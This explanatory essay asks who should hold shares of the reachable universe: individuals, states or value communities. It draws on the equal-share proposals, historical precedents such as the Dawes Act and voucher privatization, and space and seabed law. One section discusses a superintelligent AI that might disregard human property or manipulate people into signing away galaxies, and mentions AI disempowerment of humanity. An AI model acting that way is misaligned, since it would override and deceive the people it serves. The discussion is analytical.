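# Who should hold shares of the cosmos: persons, states or value communities

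## What is being divided and what a share consists of

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Almost all of it lies in other galaxies. Some people who expect advanced AI to greatly speed up technology have started to ask how humanity should divide the endowment. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that widespread space settlement could begin perhaps only a few years after people see it coming. The likely default is "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab a resource keeps it indefinitely.

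Any rule meant to replace that default has to specify who holds each share. A share here is an entitlement to a stated part of the endowment, or to decide how that part is used. The holder is the person, state or community that has the share in its name and makes those decisions. Three kinds of holder are plausible enough to compare: individual persons, existing states, and value communities, which are groups that define themselves by shared aims or ideals, regardless of their members' citizenship or where they live.

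### How large the endowment is

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach places beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), puts it at a present-day distance of 16.5 billion light years and calls everything inside it the affectable universe. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can now observe lie within it. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the horizon at the same distance, which corresponds to a redshift (the stretching of light from receding galaxies) of about 1.8, and notes that such a horizon exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates.

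Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies include about 4 billion and about 20 billion, which conflict less than they seem to. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how far self-copying probes could travel. They assumed that the observable universe contains 170 billion evenly spread "bright" galaxies, and found that 4.13 billion are within range of a probe launched at 99% of light speed. *A Map of the Universe* gives the same figure of 170 billion, but only for galaxies above a standard reference brightness. Ord starts from a later estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, which gives 17.5 billion within the reach of light, and rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty.

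Two differences, each a factor of about two, explain most of the gap, and rounding explains the rest. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast and lose speed as space expands, so even the fastest travel no further than about 13.3 billion light years. A sphere of that radius has roughly half the volume that light can reach. Ord also uses a density of galaxies a little more than twice theirs.

Ord's 20 billion is a count of galaxies, which vary enormously in size, though some writers quote it as a number of Milky Way equivalents by mass. Converting it to Milky Ways takes a separate calculation. *A Map of the Universe* gives the figures for a rough one, by stars instead of mass. Earth's radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, and the Milky Way has about 200 billion. Dividing the first by the second gives 10 billion Milky Ways, which is between the two published counts.

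Travel speed matters more than any of this, because reachable volume grows with the cube of distance. The counts below are for a living population of 8 billion.

| Speed | Galaxies within reach | Per living person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | one galaxy for every 69 people |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million | one for every 10 or 11 people |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | about half a galaxy |
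| Light speed (Ord's count) | 20 billion | 2.5 galaxies |

Ord puts the total at 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, or between 125 billion and 12.5 trillion for each person alive. *Cosmic endowment*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, gives a lower total of 4 × 10²⁰, which is still 50 billion stars per person.

Because these numbers are so uncertain, it makes sense to write shares as fractions of whatever proves reachable. The standard model of dark energy, the presumed cause of the acceleration, may be wrong, and other civilizations may already hold part of the territory. Location also matters, even between shares of equal size. Ord calculates that a traveler can go out only half the radius of the affectable universe and still return. The sphere within that distance contains about 2 billion galaxies. Settlements beyond it, in roughly nine in ten affectable galaxies, could never send anything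 home. This undercuts a suggestion in *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply to the closing chapter of the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2040, that people with no other plans for their share could "mine it and send the output home to Earth."

There is little physical reason to hurry. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total. The pressure to settle the matter early comes from the chance that somebody else will claim the galaxies first.

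### Why divide it at all

Idealized values are what a person or group would want after learning more and reflecting longer under good conditions. If everyone's idealized values converged, the choice of holder would matter much less, because a galaxy would be put to much the same use whoever held it.

People may go on disagreeing about what is good and wanting things for themselves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the example of people who want simulated copies of themselves, which are worth a lot to the person who wants them and very little to others. Dividing the endowment lets such people pursue their own ends without first settling whose ends are best.

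Dividing the cosmos into shares is one response among several, and alone it can waste a great deal. In Forethought's stylized case, people each get a utility of 1 if they spend their resources on their own simulations, and 1,000 if they agree to fund a good that all of them value. A sensible division therefore leaves room for deals afterwards. It may also leave some of the endowment undivided, since Forethought keeps open the options of governing part of it collectively or setting aside nature reserves among the stars.

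### Roles, weights and powers

Arguments about who should get the cosmos often confuse four roles: negotiator, holder, administrator and beneficiary. In a workplace pension, for example, a union negotiates the scheme, a worker holds the account and chooses what to do with it, a fund manager administers the money, and a widow may end up living on it. The same person can fill several of these roles, but a rule for the cosmic endowment should assign each one separately.

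Governments would probably negotiate any treaty on the subject, but that doesn't mean they should hold the shares. Future generations and digital people might benefit from shares without holding any, and Forethought lists the standing of both among its open questions. In practice, the holder is most easily confused with the administrator. One test is whether the nominal holder can remove or overrule the administrator. If not, the administrator is effectively the holder.

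The choice of holder also leaves open how much each holder receives. Shares could be equal, or weighted by population or wealth. Persons, for example, could hold equal shares, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed, or shares in proportion to their current wealth. For the wealth-based division, *if stars were given out today* calculates that each dollar would bring roughly 4.4 million stars in the affectable universe. The 39.5% of people with less than $10,000 have 0.5% of the wealth, so they would receive 0.5% of the stars. Much of the dispute over the AI 2040 epilogue, in which wealth from before advanced AI becomes permanent cosmic property, is about how shares are weighted and whether they can be sold, and does not affect the case for states or value communities as holders.

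A share is also a bundle of powers, and a rule can grant some and withhold others.

- Use is the basic power, and it may come with limits. Forethought asks whether holders should be free to create beings that suffer egregiously.
- Sale covers more than outright transfer. An inalienable share is one that its holder cannot sell, pledge or give away. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* would extend the ban to thousand-year leases, sensibly, because a long enough lease does the work of a sale.
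- Bequest settles where the share goes when the holder is gone. Persons die, but states also break up, and a value community can lose its last member.
- Delegation lets a holder appoint somebody else to manage the share, ideally with a right to take it back.

These powers affect how much the initial choice of holder matters. People with all four could sell their shares to a state or pool them with like-minded strangers, so a division among persons can turn into something close to a division among states or value communities. The reverse is harder, because a resident of a share-holding state has nothing to sell or pool unless the rule provides it.

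### A small example and four tests

Suppose there are 1,000 identical galaxies and 100 people, who live in three states and each hold one of three sets of idealized values, X, Y or Z.

| | Values X | Values Y | Values Z | All residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 40 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| State B | 8 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| State C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

If states hold the shares and are weighted by population, A receives 600 galaxies, B 300 and C 100, which is ten per resident in each state. If the states are still the holders but are weighted equally, each receives 333⅓ galaxies, or about 5.6 per resident in A and 33⅓ in C.

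Even if the weights stay at ten galaxies per person, the division depends on who holds the shares. If persons hold them and follow their own values, 500 galaxies go to X, 300 to Y and 200 to Z. If states hold them and each state follows its largest group, X gets all 600 of A's galaxies, Y gets B's 300 and Z gets C's 100. Z then has half as many galaxies as it would if persons held the shares. Real states compromise more, so this is an extreme case.

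Four tests then apply to each kind of holder. The first is exit, which is whether people can leave a group and whether they can take their part of the resources with them as a portable share. For the 15 people in State A who hold Y, that part would be 150 galaxies. The second is how well protected people are if they stay as an internal minority, meaning people inside a share-holding group whose aims differ from those of whoever controls it. The third is manipulation, or gaming the rule, mainly by splitting or merging claimants to obtain a larger total. Under equal shares per state, State A could declare itself two states and collect 500 galaxies instead of 333⅓. The fourth is acceptance by powerful actors, which depends on their disagreement point, or what each expects to get if no agreement is reached.

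### Whether any human claim would survive

All of this assumes that human claims will still count once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at practically everything) exists. An objection from January 2026 is that they won't, because property rests on the force of its owner or a state, and a superintelligent AI would have more force than either. It would have no more reason to respect government property records than the Spanish had to respect Aztec ownership of gold. Even an AI that nominally honored contracts could get people to sign away their galaxies. Several AIs might recognize one another's property, as states do, but not that of humans. And an AI that truly cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

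In reply, the writer Scott Alexander agreed that it isn't obvious property will survive, but defended its survival as one scenario worth considering. If AI is misaligned, he wrote, nobody gets anything. If it is aligned, he thinks developers may well have used the method they attempt now, training it to follow a written specification. The specification would require it to serve its users, obey the law and defer to a corporate board, which the government would eventually join. A chief executive who wanted to rewrite it for personal gain would have to get past the alignment team, the shareholders and the state. Government and money could then survive, partly because the people in charge have a stake in both and partly because nobody would have time to replace these institutions.

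Alexander's scenario needs a lot to go right. Critics answered that a whole company acting together might shut out the rest of the world, and that a document written for chatbots may not bind something much smarter. Still, the possibility of a benevolent AI is a strong argument against weighting shares by present wealth, and a weaker one against a new division. Unless it kept control itself, an AI that set aside existing property to treat everyone fairly would have to put somebody in charge of the galaxies, and it would face the same choice between persons, states and value communities.

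*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a middle position: on the current path, humanity will probably survive, and perhaps live well, while AIs keep nearly all of the endowment. Shares expressed as fractions would still work reasonably well in that case, because even a thousandth of Ord's 20 billion galaxies is 20 million, and people would still have to decide who holds them.

A comparison of holders must therefore assume that humans, or some authority acting for them, keep effective control of at least part of the endowment and follow the rule they adopt. It must also assume that someone can enforce shares across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes placing a night-watchman AI on every departing probe, limited to keeping the peace and enforcing a few basic rules, and such an AI could perhaps enforce the shares. The comparison need not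 assume that anyone's bank balance or company stock survives.

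## Equal shares for every person

The simplest rule gives every living person an equal share, which is ten galaxies each in the example with 100 people. Nobody has to win a vote before they can decide about a galaxy.

Anyone drafting such a rule has to settle five things:

1. Fix a date. Everyone alive at that moment qualifies. About 360,000 births and 170,000 deaths occur every day, so moving the date by one day changes the position of roughly half a million people.
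2. Register everyone. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so the rule needs a long period for late claims and a reserve to pay them from.
3. Assign equal shares. This takes some definition of "equal" for galaxies that differ in size and distance.
4. Set a release schedule. Holders could get full control at once or bit by bit.
5. Allow or forbid sale, and decide whether gifts, loans and leases count as sales.

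Most of the disagreement is about sale.

### Inheritance Day

Eric Drexler proposed the rule in *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book about nanotechnology. In a single distribution, each person would receive "genuine, permanent, transferable ownership" of an equal share of the resources of space. People who had children later would provide for them out of their own shares. Drexler thought this would let groups pursue different futures and would reward frugal people over wasteful ones. The plan depended on what he called active shields, automated defenses that protect people from aggression and theft. Others now give much the same job to a night-watchman AI.

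*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, develops the idea most fully, under the name Inheritance Day. They argue that civilization serves people's interests, imperfectly, because people can offer skills or capital in exchange. They expect that once artificial general intelligence (AGI, by which they mean AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks) is in wide use, human skills will be worth little or nothing, and the economy will grow so fast that capital earns extraordinary returns. Many people have no capital and would therefore need to be given some.

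Redistribution could take from people who already own things, but they would resist. Peterson and colleagues add that continual redistribution appears to reward high birth rates, which creates more opposition. Almost all of Earth's land already has an owner, but space, as far as anyone knows, does not. Distributing unclaimed resources once therefore avoids both objections. Peterson and colleagues treat a basic income as a separate question, since a society could adopt either policy or both.

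This slightly understates the political difficulty. A company that expects to reach the galaxies first would lose only what it expected to gain, but it might fight as hard as if it were losing property it already owned.

In the past, people mostly came to own unoccupied land by homesteading, which means settling and developing it. Peterson and colleagues object that homesteading starts a race, and that whatever the racers spend on arriving first is wasted. Suppose a galaxy is worth 100 units to whoever gets it, and four evenly matched claimants compete for it. Each has a one in four chance of winning, so each could rationally spend up to 25 units on speed, and together they could use up all 100. On Earth, a race at least brought land into use sooner. In space that benefit is tiny, because so little value is lost by waiting.

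### What the Coase theorem leaves out

Once people have their shares, Peterson and colleagues expect trade to put the resources to good use. They rely on the Coase theorem. If property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will keep trading until no further trade could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. This holds regardless of who owned what at the start.

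For example, suppose Ana would sell a galaxy for anything over 3 units, and Ben would pay up to 8. Any price in between leaves both better off, so Ben ends up with the galaxy. If Ben had owned it from the start, he would have kept it.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore transaction costs, which could be large. If finding each other, checking the title and enforcing the contract would cost Ana and Ben 6 units, they won't trade, because they would gain only 5 from it. Deals among many people are even harder, because a good that everybody values may need contributions from millions of holders, and each of them does better by letting the others pay.

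Efficiency is also a weak standard. Giving all 1,000 galaxies to one person would be efficient in this sense, provided that person wanted them, because nobody could help the other 99 without making the owner worse off. So the theorem supports letting people trade, but gives little support for equal starting shares. The case for equality has to rest on fairness, or on the worry that people with nothing to trade will end up with little.

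Taken alone, the theorem also seems to favor giving everyone full title immediately. Peterson and colleagues advise against that, because nobody on Inheritance Day will have any experience of managing such wealth. They compare this to the situation of rich parents, who typically set up a trust that releases money to underage heirs gradually. People would get some of their resources at once and could trade them, while a trust would hold most of the rest and pay it out over time. If each person in the example gets one galaxy now and nine later, somebody who sells the first for very little will still receive the other nine.

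The trust only works if people can't sell the later installments in advance. Companies already buy lottery winners' future payments for cash, and they would presumably buy future installments of galaxies too.

Releasing shares slowly would lose very little of the cosmos. Peterson and colleagues quote the investor Jaan Tallinn, who estimated that continued political squabbling loses 50 galaxies per second. Toby Ord's estimate of three per year is lower by a factor of about 500 million. If Ord is anywhere near right, there is time to register everybody properly and distribute the shares slowly.

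### What counts as equal

Peterson and colleagues call the definition of an equal share an unsolved problem, because people will value the same galaxies differently. Two people can use the rule "I cut, you choose", in which one divides the resources and the other picks first. For larger groups, Peterson and colleagues point to newer methods, including one that Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie published in 2016. It guarantees, for any number of people, that nobody will prefer another person's portion to their own. But the guaranteed limit on the number of steps for *n* people is a tower of six *n*'s, each the exponent of the one below, which is far too large to be practical even for three people.

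An auction with equal budgets is more practical. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 galaxies are close to Earth, 800 are remote, and people disagree about how much distance matters. Each of the 100 people gets 100 points, which they can spend only on galaxies, and the auctioneer adjusts prices until demand matches supply. If a close galaxy ends up at 25 points and a remote one at 6.25, fifty people might buy four close galaxies each, and the other fifty might buy sixteen remote ones each. Nobody has grounds for envy, because everybody could have bought the other bundle. Everyone has the same buying power, though some people end up with four times as many galaxies as others.

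This method requires people to bid sensibly for things they know almost nothing about, so most would need an adviser they could trust. A cruder method is to give everyone a random sample of galaxies from every distance and let them swap afterwards, if the rule allows it.

### The version in AI 2040

The most prominent recent version appears in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The division of space appears in the epilogue and in a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept it out of the main text because they worried about how Washington policymakers would react to auctions for galaxies.

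Claims to space are distributed broadly among the world's people, who can trade them for assets on Earth. The supplement suggests a possible waiting period before anyone may sell, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic. Rules against slavery and torture apply in every galaxy, whoever owns it, although working out exactly what those rules cover might require advanced AI. The epilogue accepts that some people will buy up other people's galaxies and that the wealthy will end up controlling much of space. One of the scenario's authors has said that the details mainly make the picture concrete, and that in practice humanity should leave most of these questions to AIs, if they are philosophically competent by then.

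The plan also sets aside a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. If 100 people shared 1,000 galaxies, each would get nine, and the remaining 100 galaxies would go to the altruists. If five people qualified, each would get another 20, for a total of 29. The gap grows quickly as altruists make up a smaller share of the population. With 20 billion galaxies, 8 billion people and a million recognized altruists, each altruist would get 2,000 galaxies on top of the 2.25 that everyone gets. Whoever decided who qualified would therefore have extraordinary power.

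A critic of the epilogue, writing in July 2026, thinks such a prize would be unusually easy to game and doubts it would change behavior much, since people who fear permanent inequality will try to get rich rather than count on a reward for being good. Announcing the prize in advance would also make good deeds weaker evidence of altruism, while a prize kept secret until afterwards couldn't encourage anybody.

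Another reader objected to the broad distribution itself because it would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Any rule that gives everyone a share would do this. The best reply was that people fought for centuries over whose religion should win, and that agreeing to tolerate each other worked better than most other arrangements they tried.

### Should people be able to sell?

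The July critic, who would also ban thousand-year leases, objects mainly to letting people sell their claims at all. Luxuries have steeply diminishing returns (a tenth mansion adds little), but years of life may not. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and usable energy limits how long a mind can keep running. So a person with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

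The critic also worries that people who expect to be stuck forever with whatever they hold when AGI arrives have a reason to take reckless bets now and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement raises a similar concern, that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the transition competing for a stronger position.

The proposed remedy is to make shares inalienable, which has plenty of legal precedent. Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits or most pension rights, many countries ban the sale of organs, and a "spendthrift" clause stops the beneficiary of a trust from pledging future payments to a lender.

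But if the lifespan argument is correct and each extra galaxy adds that much life, holders who understood this would demand an enormous price, and few would sell. The argument is therefore strongest against sales by people who misjudge what they own. A waiting period and good advice might protect most of them without a permanent ban.

A better argument for restricting sales applies even to fully informed sellers. Each sale makes a negligible difference to who runs the universe, so no seller has a reason to refuse. But thousands of sales together can make one owner rich enough to get the rules changed.

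Suppose 40 of the 100 people each sell nine of their ten galaxies to two buyers who hold values X. The sellers are a cross-section of the population: 20 hold X, 12 hold Y and 8 hold Z. The two buyers end up with 380 galaxies. The number owned by people with values X rises from 500 to 680, while the number falls from 300 to 192 for Y and from 200 to 128 for Z. Every seller was willing, but the Z holders who kept their galaxies now share the cosmos with two people who own more than a third of it.

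A ban on selling shares would block trades that both sides want. Many people would gladly trade nine galaxies they will never visit for a better life on Earth. Critics of such sales answer that the law already stops people from selling themselves into slavery, even willingly. That comparison is strained, because someone who sells nine galaxies and keeps one is still richer than anyone in history.

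A strict ban on transfers also blocks many that nobody would want to prevent. Two people couldn't swap a large remote galaxy for a small close one, and nobody could donate a galaxy to a nature reserve. Holders could still use their galaxies for a common purpose, because that involves no transfer. But if the ban treats binding promises about use as disguised leases, they would have to trust each other not to drop out.

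### Could buyers afford it?

One skeptic doubts that many people would sell their shares. Giving everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would create so much capital that all the money on Earth might not be enough to persuade more than a small minority to sell, even if most people cared only mildly about their galaxies.

Today's wealth gives a rough idea of how much buyers could pay for people's shares. The Swiss bank UBS estimates that the world's dollar millionaires own about $220 trillion. If they spent all of it on shares, they could pay each seller at most $220 trillion divided by the number of sellers.

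| People who sell their whole share | Most that buyers could pay each |
|---|---|
| Everyone | $27,500 |
| Half | $55,000 |
| One in ten | $275,000 |
| One in a hundred | $2.75 million |

In AI 2040, a "citizen's dividend" reaches $1.6 million per person per year by 2035, according to *Introducing Plan A*. People with that income would hardly notice $27,500, though the buyers' fortunes would also have grown by then.

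The skeptic is probably right that nobody could buy out the whole population, but someone could buy out a large minority. Some people, especially those who want to live a traditional life on Earth, will put almost no value on a distant galaxy, so they will sell first and cheaply. Buyers could also pay by borrowing against the galaxies they are buying, or by promising the sellers part of whatever those galaxies produce.

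The buyers' advantage might not last, either. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander imagines a benevolent AI that disregards existing wealth, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two, but a drafter can't count on such an AI.

A partial restriction seems safer than either extreme. If five of each person's ten galaxies are inalienable, half the endowment stays evenly spread whatever happens in the market, and people can still trade the other half. The rule could also set a waiting period for the tradable half and cap how much any one holder may accumulate.

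### The Dawes Act

The United States once tried individual shares with a waiting period. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations that tribes held in common and assign plots to individuals. Originally, the head of a family received 160 acres and a single adult 80. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it. The government treated the leftover land as "surplus" and opened much of it to settlers. Tribes and their members had about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

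Sales by individuals account for only a minority of the 90 million acres lost. Around 60 million were surplus or ceded land that never reached individual owners. Roughly 27 million acres, about two-thirds of the land the government had allotted, later passed out of Native ownership through sales, fraud, debt and unpaid taxes.

The Burke Act of 1906 weakened the waiting period by letting officials end the trust early for anyone they judged competent. The owner could then sell the land but also had to pay property tax on it, often without the cash to do so. A waiting period for galaxies would be just as weak if a later government could shorten it.

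Land that stayed in trust had a different problem, because it passed to heirs in smaller and smaller fractions. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners, where the owner with the smallest share received one cent every 177 years. A galaxy would be easier to divide, since 439 heirs splitting 100 billion stars equally would each get more than 200 million. Still, a rule that bans sale but allows inheritance needs some way for co-owners to make decisions without unanimous consent.

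The analogy fails in an important respect because allotment broke up land that tribes already owned and lived on, often against their will, whereas Inheritance Day would divide things that nobody has yet. The holder of an untaxed galaxy also wouldn't have to sell it to pay taxes. But in both cases, individual ownership can weaken groups. Theodore Roosevelt praised allotment in 1901 as "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass." People who want to hold galaxies in common would need a lasting way to pool their shares.

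### Voucher privatization

The July critic cites Russia as a precedent. Starting in October 1992, the government offered a privatization voucher to each of about 148 million citizens, including children. People could exchange vouchers for shares in state companies, put them in a fund or sell them for cash, and the street price mostly ranged from about $4 to $20. Managers and workers could buy shares in their own companies on favorable terms, and by 1994 these insiders held around two-thirds of the shares in the average privatized firm. A decade later, the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found that 22 business groups controlled about 40% of Russian industry.

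Vouchers were only part of the cause. In 1995 and 1996 the government handed over stakes in some of the most valuable companies, including Yukos and Norilsk Nickel, through rigged "loans for shares" auctions, which did not depend on ordinary people selling cheaply. The people who sold were often desperate, as prices rose about 25-fold in 1992 alone. People with a generous basic income could afford to wait, but they might know even less about what they were selling than Russians knew about their local factories.

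The Czech version gives more reason to doubt that a ban on sale is enough. Adult citizens could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about a week's wages, and around 6 million did so in each of two rounds. They couldn't legally sell the points, but they could use them to bid for companies or assign them to an investment fund. Funds collected roughly 70% of the points in the first round, and banks in which the state still had large stakes ran many of the biggest funds.

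The best-known independent group was Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection to the university. It promised people ten times what they had paid. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence. Elsewhere, managers sold companies' assets cheaply to other firms they owned, a practice that Czechs called tunneling.

Control became concentrated even though the vouchers weren't for sale, because people had delegated it to managers they couldn't easily remove. Unlike Czech factories, galaxies can sit untouched for centuries without losing much value, so their holders have less need to hand them to a manager quickly. But almost nobody could settle a galaxy alone, so most holders would rely on a company or an AI system. An inalienable share would give them little control unless they also had the right to dismiss that company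 or system.

Peterson and colleagues suggest learning from Poland, where the government kept some of the shares in privatized companies, gave some to employees and divided the rest among competing national funds, with one fund leading the modernization of each company. Some 27 million people received vouchers for the funds. With such funds, people don't have to pick a good company or galaxy themselves, but the fund managers gain a great deal of power, so the right to dismiss them matters here too.

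### Children, future people and digital minds

"Every living person" includes about 2.4 billion children. If 30 of the 100 people in the example are children, their guardians will control 300 galaxies at the start. The Czechs avoided this by giving vouchers only to adults, but a one-time distribution limited to adults would leave today's children with nothing of their own. It is better to give children full shares and lock the shares until adulthood, so that guardians cannot sell or pledge them.

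People born after the date are a harder case. Under Drexler's rule, they receive only what others choose to give them, and how much they get depends heavily on family size. Two parents with ten galaxies each can leave twenty to an only child, or four to each of five children. Within a few generations, equal shares would become very unequal, even if nobody sold any.

Dividing everything again for each generation would restore equality, but it would reward whoever has the most descendants. If the 100 people became 200, each would have five galaxies. After ten doublings there would be 102,400 people with less than a hundredth of a galaxy each, and the groups that had grown fastest would hold most of the total. This is why Drexler wanted a single distribution. Peterson and colleagues accept that the choice of date may look arbitrary, but reply that space is large enough that everyone could still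 be well off.

If shares are inalienable, people can't use them to provide for their children, and Drexler's plan for later generations fails. The rule would need an exception for children, and probably for bequests. It would also have to stop buyers from abusing the exception, for instance by paying people to adopt them.

Digital minds are minds that run on computers, such as emulations of human brains or AI systems that turn out to have experiences. Nobody knows yet which of these, if any, would deserve a share. Counting them is also difficult, partly because a person could make copies to collect more shares. If shares were assigned on a fixed date, before people recognized digital minds as persons, they would all start with nothing, whether or not they deserved a share. Waiting until the philosophy is clearer would be fairer to them, but the number of claimants might grow enormously in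 the meantime. A reserve for claimants whom people recognize later would only partly solve the problem, since nobody knows how large it should be.

Another option is to require anyone who creates a new person, whether a child or a digital mind, to give that person a minimum endowment out of their own share. A hundredth of a galaxy, or around a billion stars, would be ample. The total would stay fixed, and nobody could enlarge their side's holdings by having more children or running more copies. But people who had sold everything could no longer lawfully have a child, which is another reason to make part of each share impossible to sell.

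## Shares for existing states, and what space and seabed treaties provide

Dividing the cosmos among states would at least be familiar, since governments already share out fishing grounds and satellite positions. But international law mostly hasn't given each country a claim to a part of space. The main treaties on space and the deep seabed forbid states to own the resources they cover, and the regimes that do give every country a portion deal with more modest resources, such as fish and radio frequencies.

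### What the space treaties allow

The basic text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United Nations (2002) published with four later space treaties. Three of its articles bear on who could hold a share.

- Article I requires that the use of space benefit all countries, and leaves every state free to take part.
- Article II makes space "not subject to national appropriation", whether a state claims sovereignty, occupies a place or tries "any other means".
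- Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies and citizens do in space, and obliges it to authorize and supervise them.

States therefore have permission to use space and a duty to police their own people there, but no territory.

The treaty is not limited to the solar system, so as written it covers every galaxy in the endowment. A later agreement that gave State A title to 600 galaxies would almost certainly conflict with Article II, and its drafters would have to amend or replace the treaty. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but it binds only those that do, and the others could still treat every share as an illegal claim. A party can also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

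Leaving title with humanity and giving states only a right of use might avoid the conflict. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a report opposing the privatization of space, describes Rebecca Lowe's scheme for an international committee to rent out plots on the Moon for limited periods. Leases are harder to adapt to galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a tenant would need millions of years just to arrive, and a lease that long would in effect be a sale.

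Article II also poses a problem for equal shares for persons, though lawyers disagree about how it applies. Some argue that it bans only "national" appropriation, so individuals and companies may own whatever they can reach. The traditional answer is that nobody can own land unless a state records and defends the title, and that a government doing this for a citizen's planet would be appropriating it by "other means". If that is right, Inheritance Day would also require a change to the treaty.

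Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, meaning that they belong to humanity as a whole and no state may claim them. Companies and individuals can't own the ground or the resources in place either. The parties promise to set up an international regime once mining is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably. They must give special consideration both to developing countries and to countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. This is the closest space law comes to a sharing formula, but the two considerations favor different countries, and the agreement doesn't set how much weight each should get.

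Few states have accepted even the Moon Agreement's terms. Common Wealth counted 17 parties in April 2025, after Saudi Arabia had left, and the leading space powers are not among them. Many people blame the common heritage principle for the low number, although Azevedo (2024) thinks they mostly misunderstand what it would require. The Agreement hardly matters for the cosmic endowment anyway, because Article 1 confines it to the solar system, which has one star out of at least 4 × 10²⁰.

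### Taking the resources without owning the place

Several countries have passed laws that try to avoid the question of who owns celestial bodies. A US act of 2015 recognizes the right of US citizens to recover space resources commercially, and adds that the United States does not thereby claim sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Under all four laws, a company may own the ore it digs up but not the ground it came from, just as a fishing crew owns what it catches on the high seas although nobody owns the sea.

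The Artemis Accords spread this reading among states that want to cooperate with NASA in exploring the Moon. The United States and seven other countries signed them in October 2020, and more than 50 countries have now signed. The Accords state that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" and provide for "safety zones" around an operation, where others should not interfere. They are a political commitment and not a treaty, so they cannot amend Article II, but they show how a large group of governments intends to read it.

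This distinction between a place and its contents makes sense for a mine on the Moon, because the Moon is still there when the mine closes, but not for a civilization that can take a planet apart for materials or capture all of a star's light. Such a civilization could use up a galaxy without ever claiming to own it. A safety zone around a star-sized operation would also keep everyone else out of that star's system. Read this way, the law would allow "seizers keepers" without anyone breaking Article II.

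As an easy precaution, Forethought suggests that any new space law or treaty require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or ownership of anything there. Governments may not bother to object, since few expect to reach another star soon. The clause would make it harder for anyone to decide alone who holds the shares, though it would not settle that question.

The United Nations committee on outer space has a working group on the law of space resources, whose work plan runs until 2027. The group is trying to agree on non-binding recommended principles. *Space governance*, an overview by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls the group slow moving. Its members are mainly concerned with mining the Moon and asteroids, so even a quick agreement would leave the legal status of galaxies under the 1967 treaty largely unchanged.

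### The seabed, where mankind is the holder

Lawyers have worked out the common heritage principle in most detail for the deep ocean floor. Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention covers the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the Convention calls "the Area". The International Seabed Authority (2022) describes Part XI as the hardest part of the Convention to negotiate.

The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* contains the core seabed rules. Article 136 declares the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Under Article 137, no state, company or person may appropriate any of it, and all rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, "on whose behalf the Authority shall act". Nobody can sell the resources in the ground, but people may sell minerals they have lawfully brought up. Article 140 requires the Authority to share the financial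 benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing states and to peoples who do not yet govern themselves.

States negotiated the seabed treaty, which names mankind as the holder, the Authority as the administrator, and peoples who have no state among the beneficiaries. Whether mankind really holds anything depends on whether it can overrule the Authority. It can't do so directly, because the Authority's assembly consists of member states with one vote each. Holding the endowment "in common" instead of dividing it among states would therefore still mean that states hold it together, unless someone creates a body that answers directly to people.

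The Convention also contains an example of "I cut, you choose". To get exploration rights to polymetallic nodules (metal-rich lumps on the seabed), an applicant from a developed country generally has to propose an area large enough for two mines and split it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then reserves one half for developing countries or its own mining enterprise. Since the applicant doesn't know which half it will keep, it has a reason to divide the area fairly. But a fair division doesn't determine who benefits from the reserved half. Subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, obtained exploration rights in reserved areas because Nauru and Tonga agreed to sponsor them.

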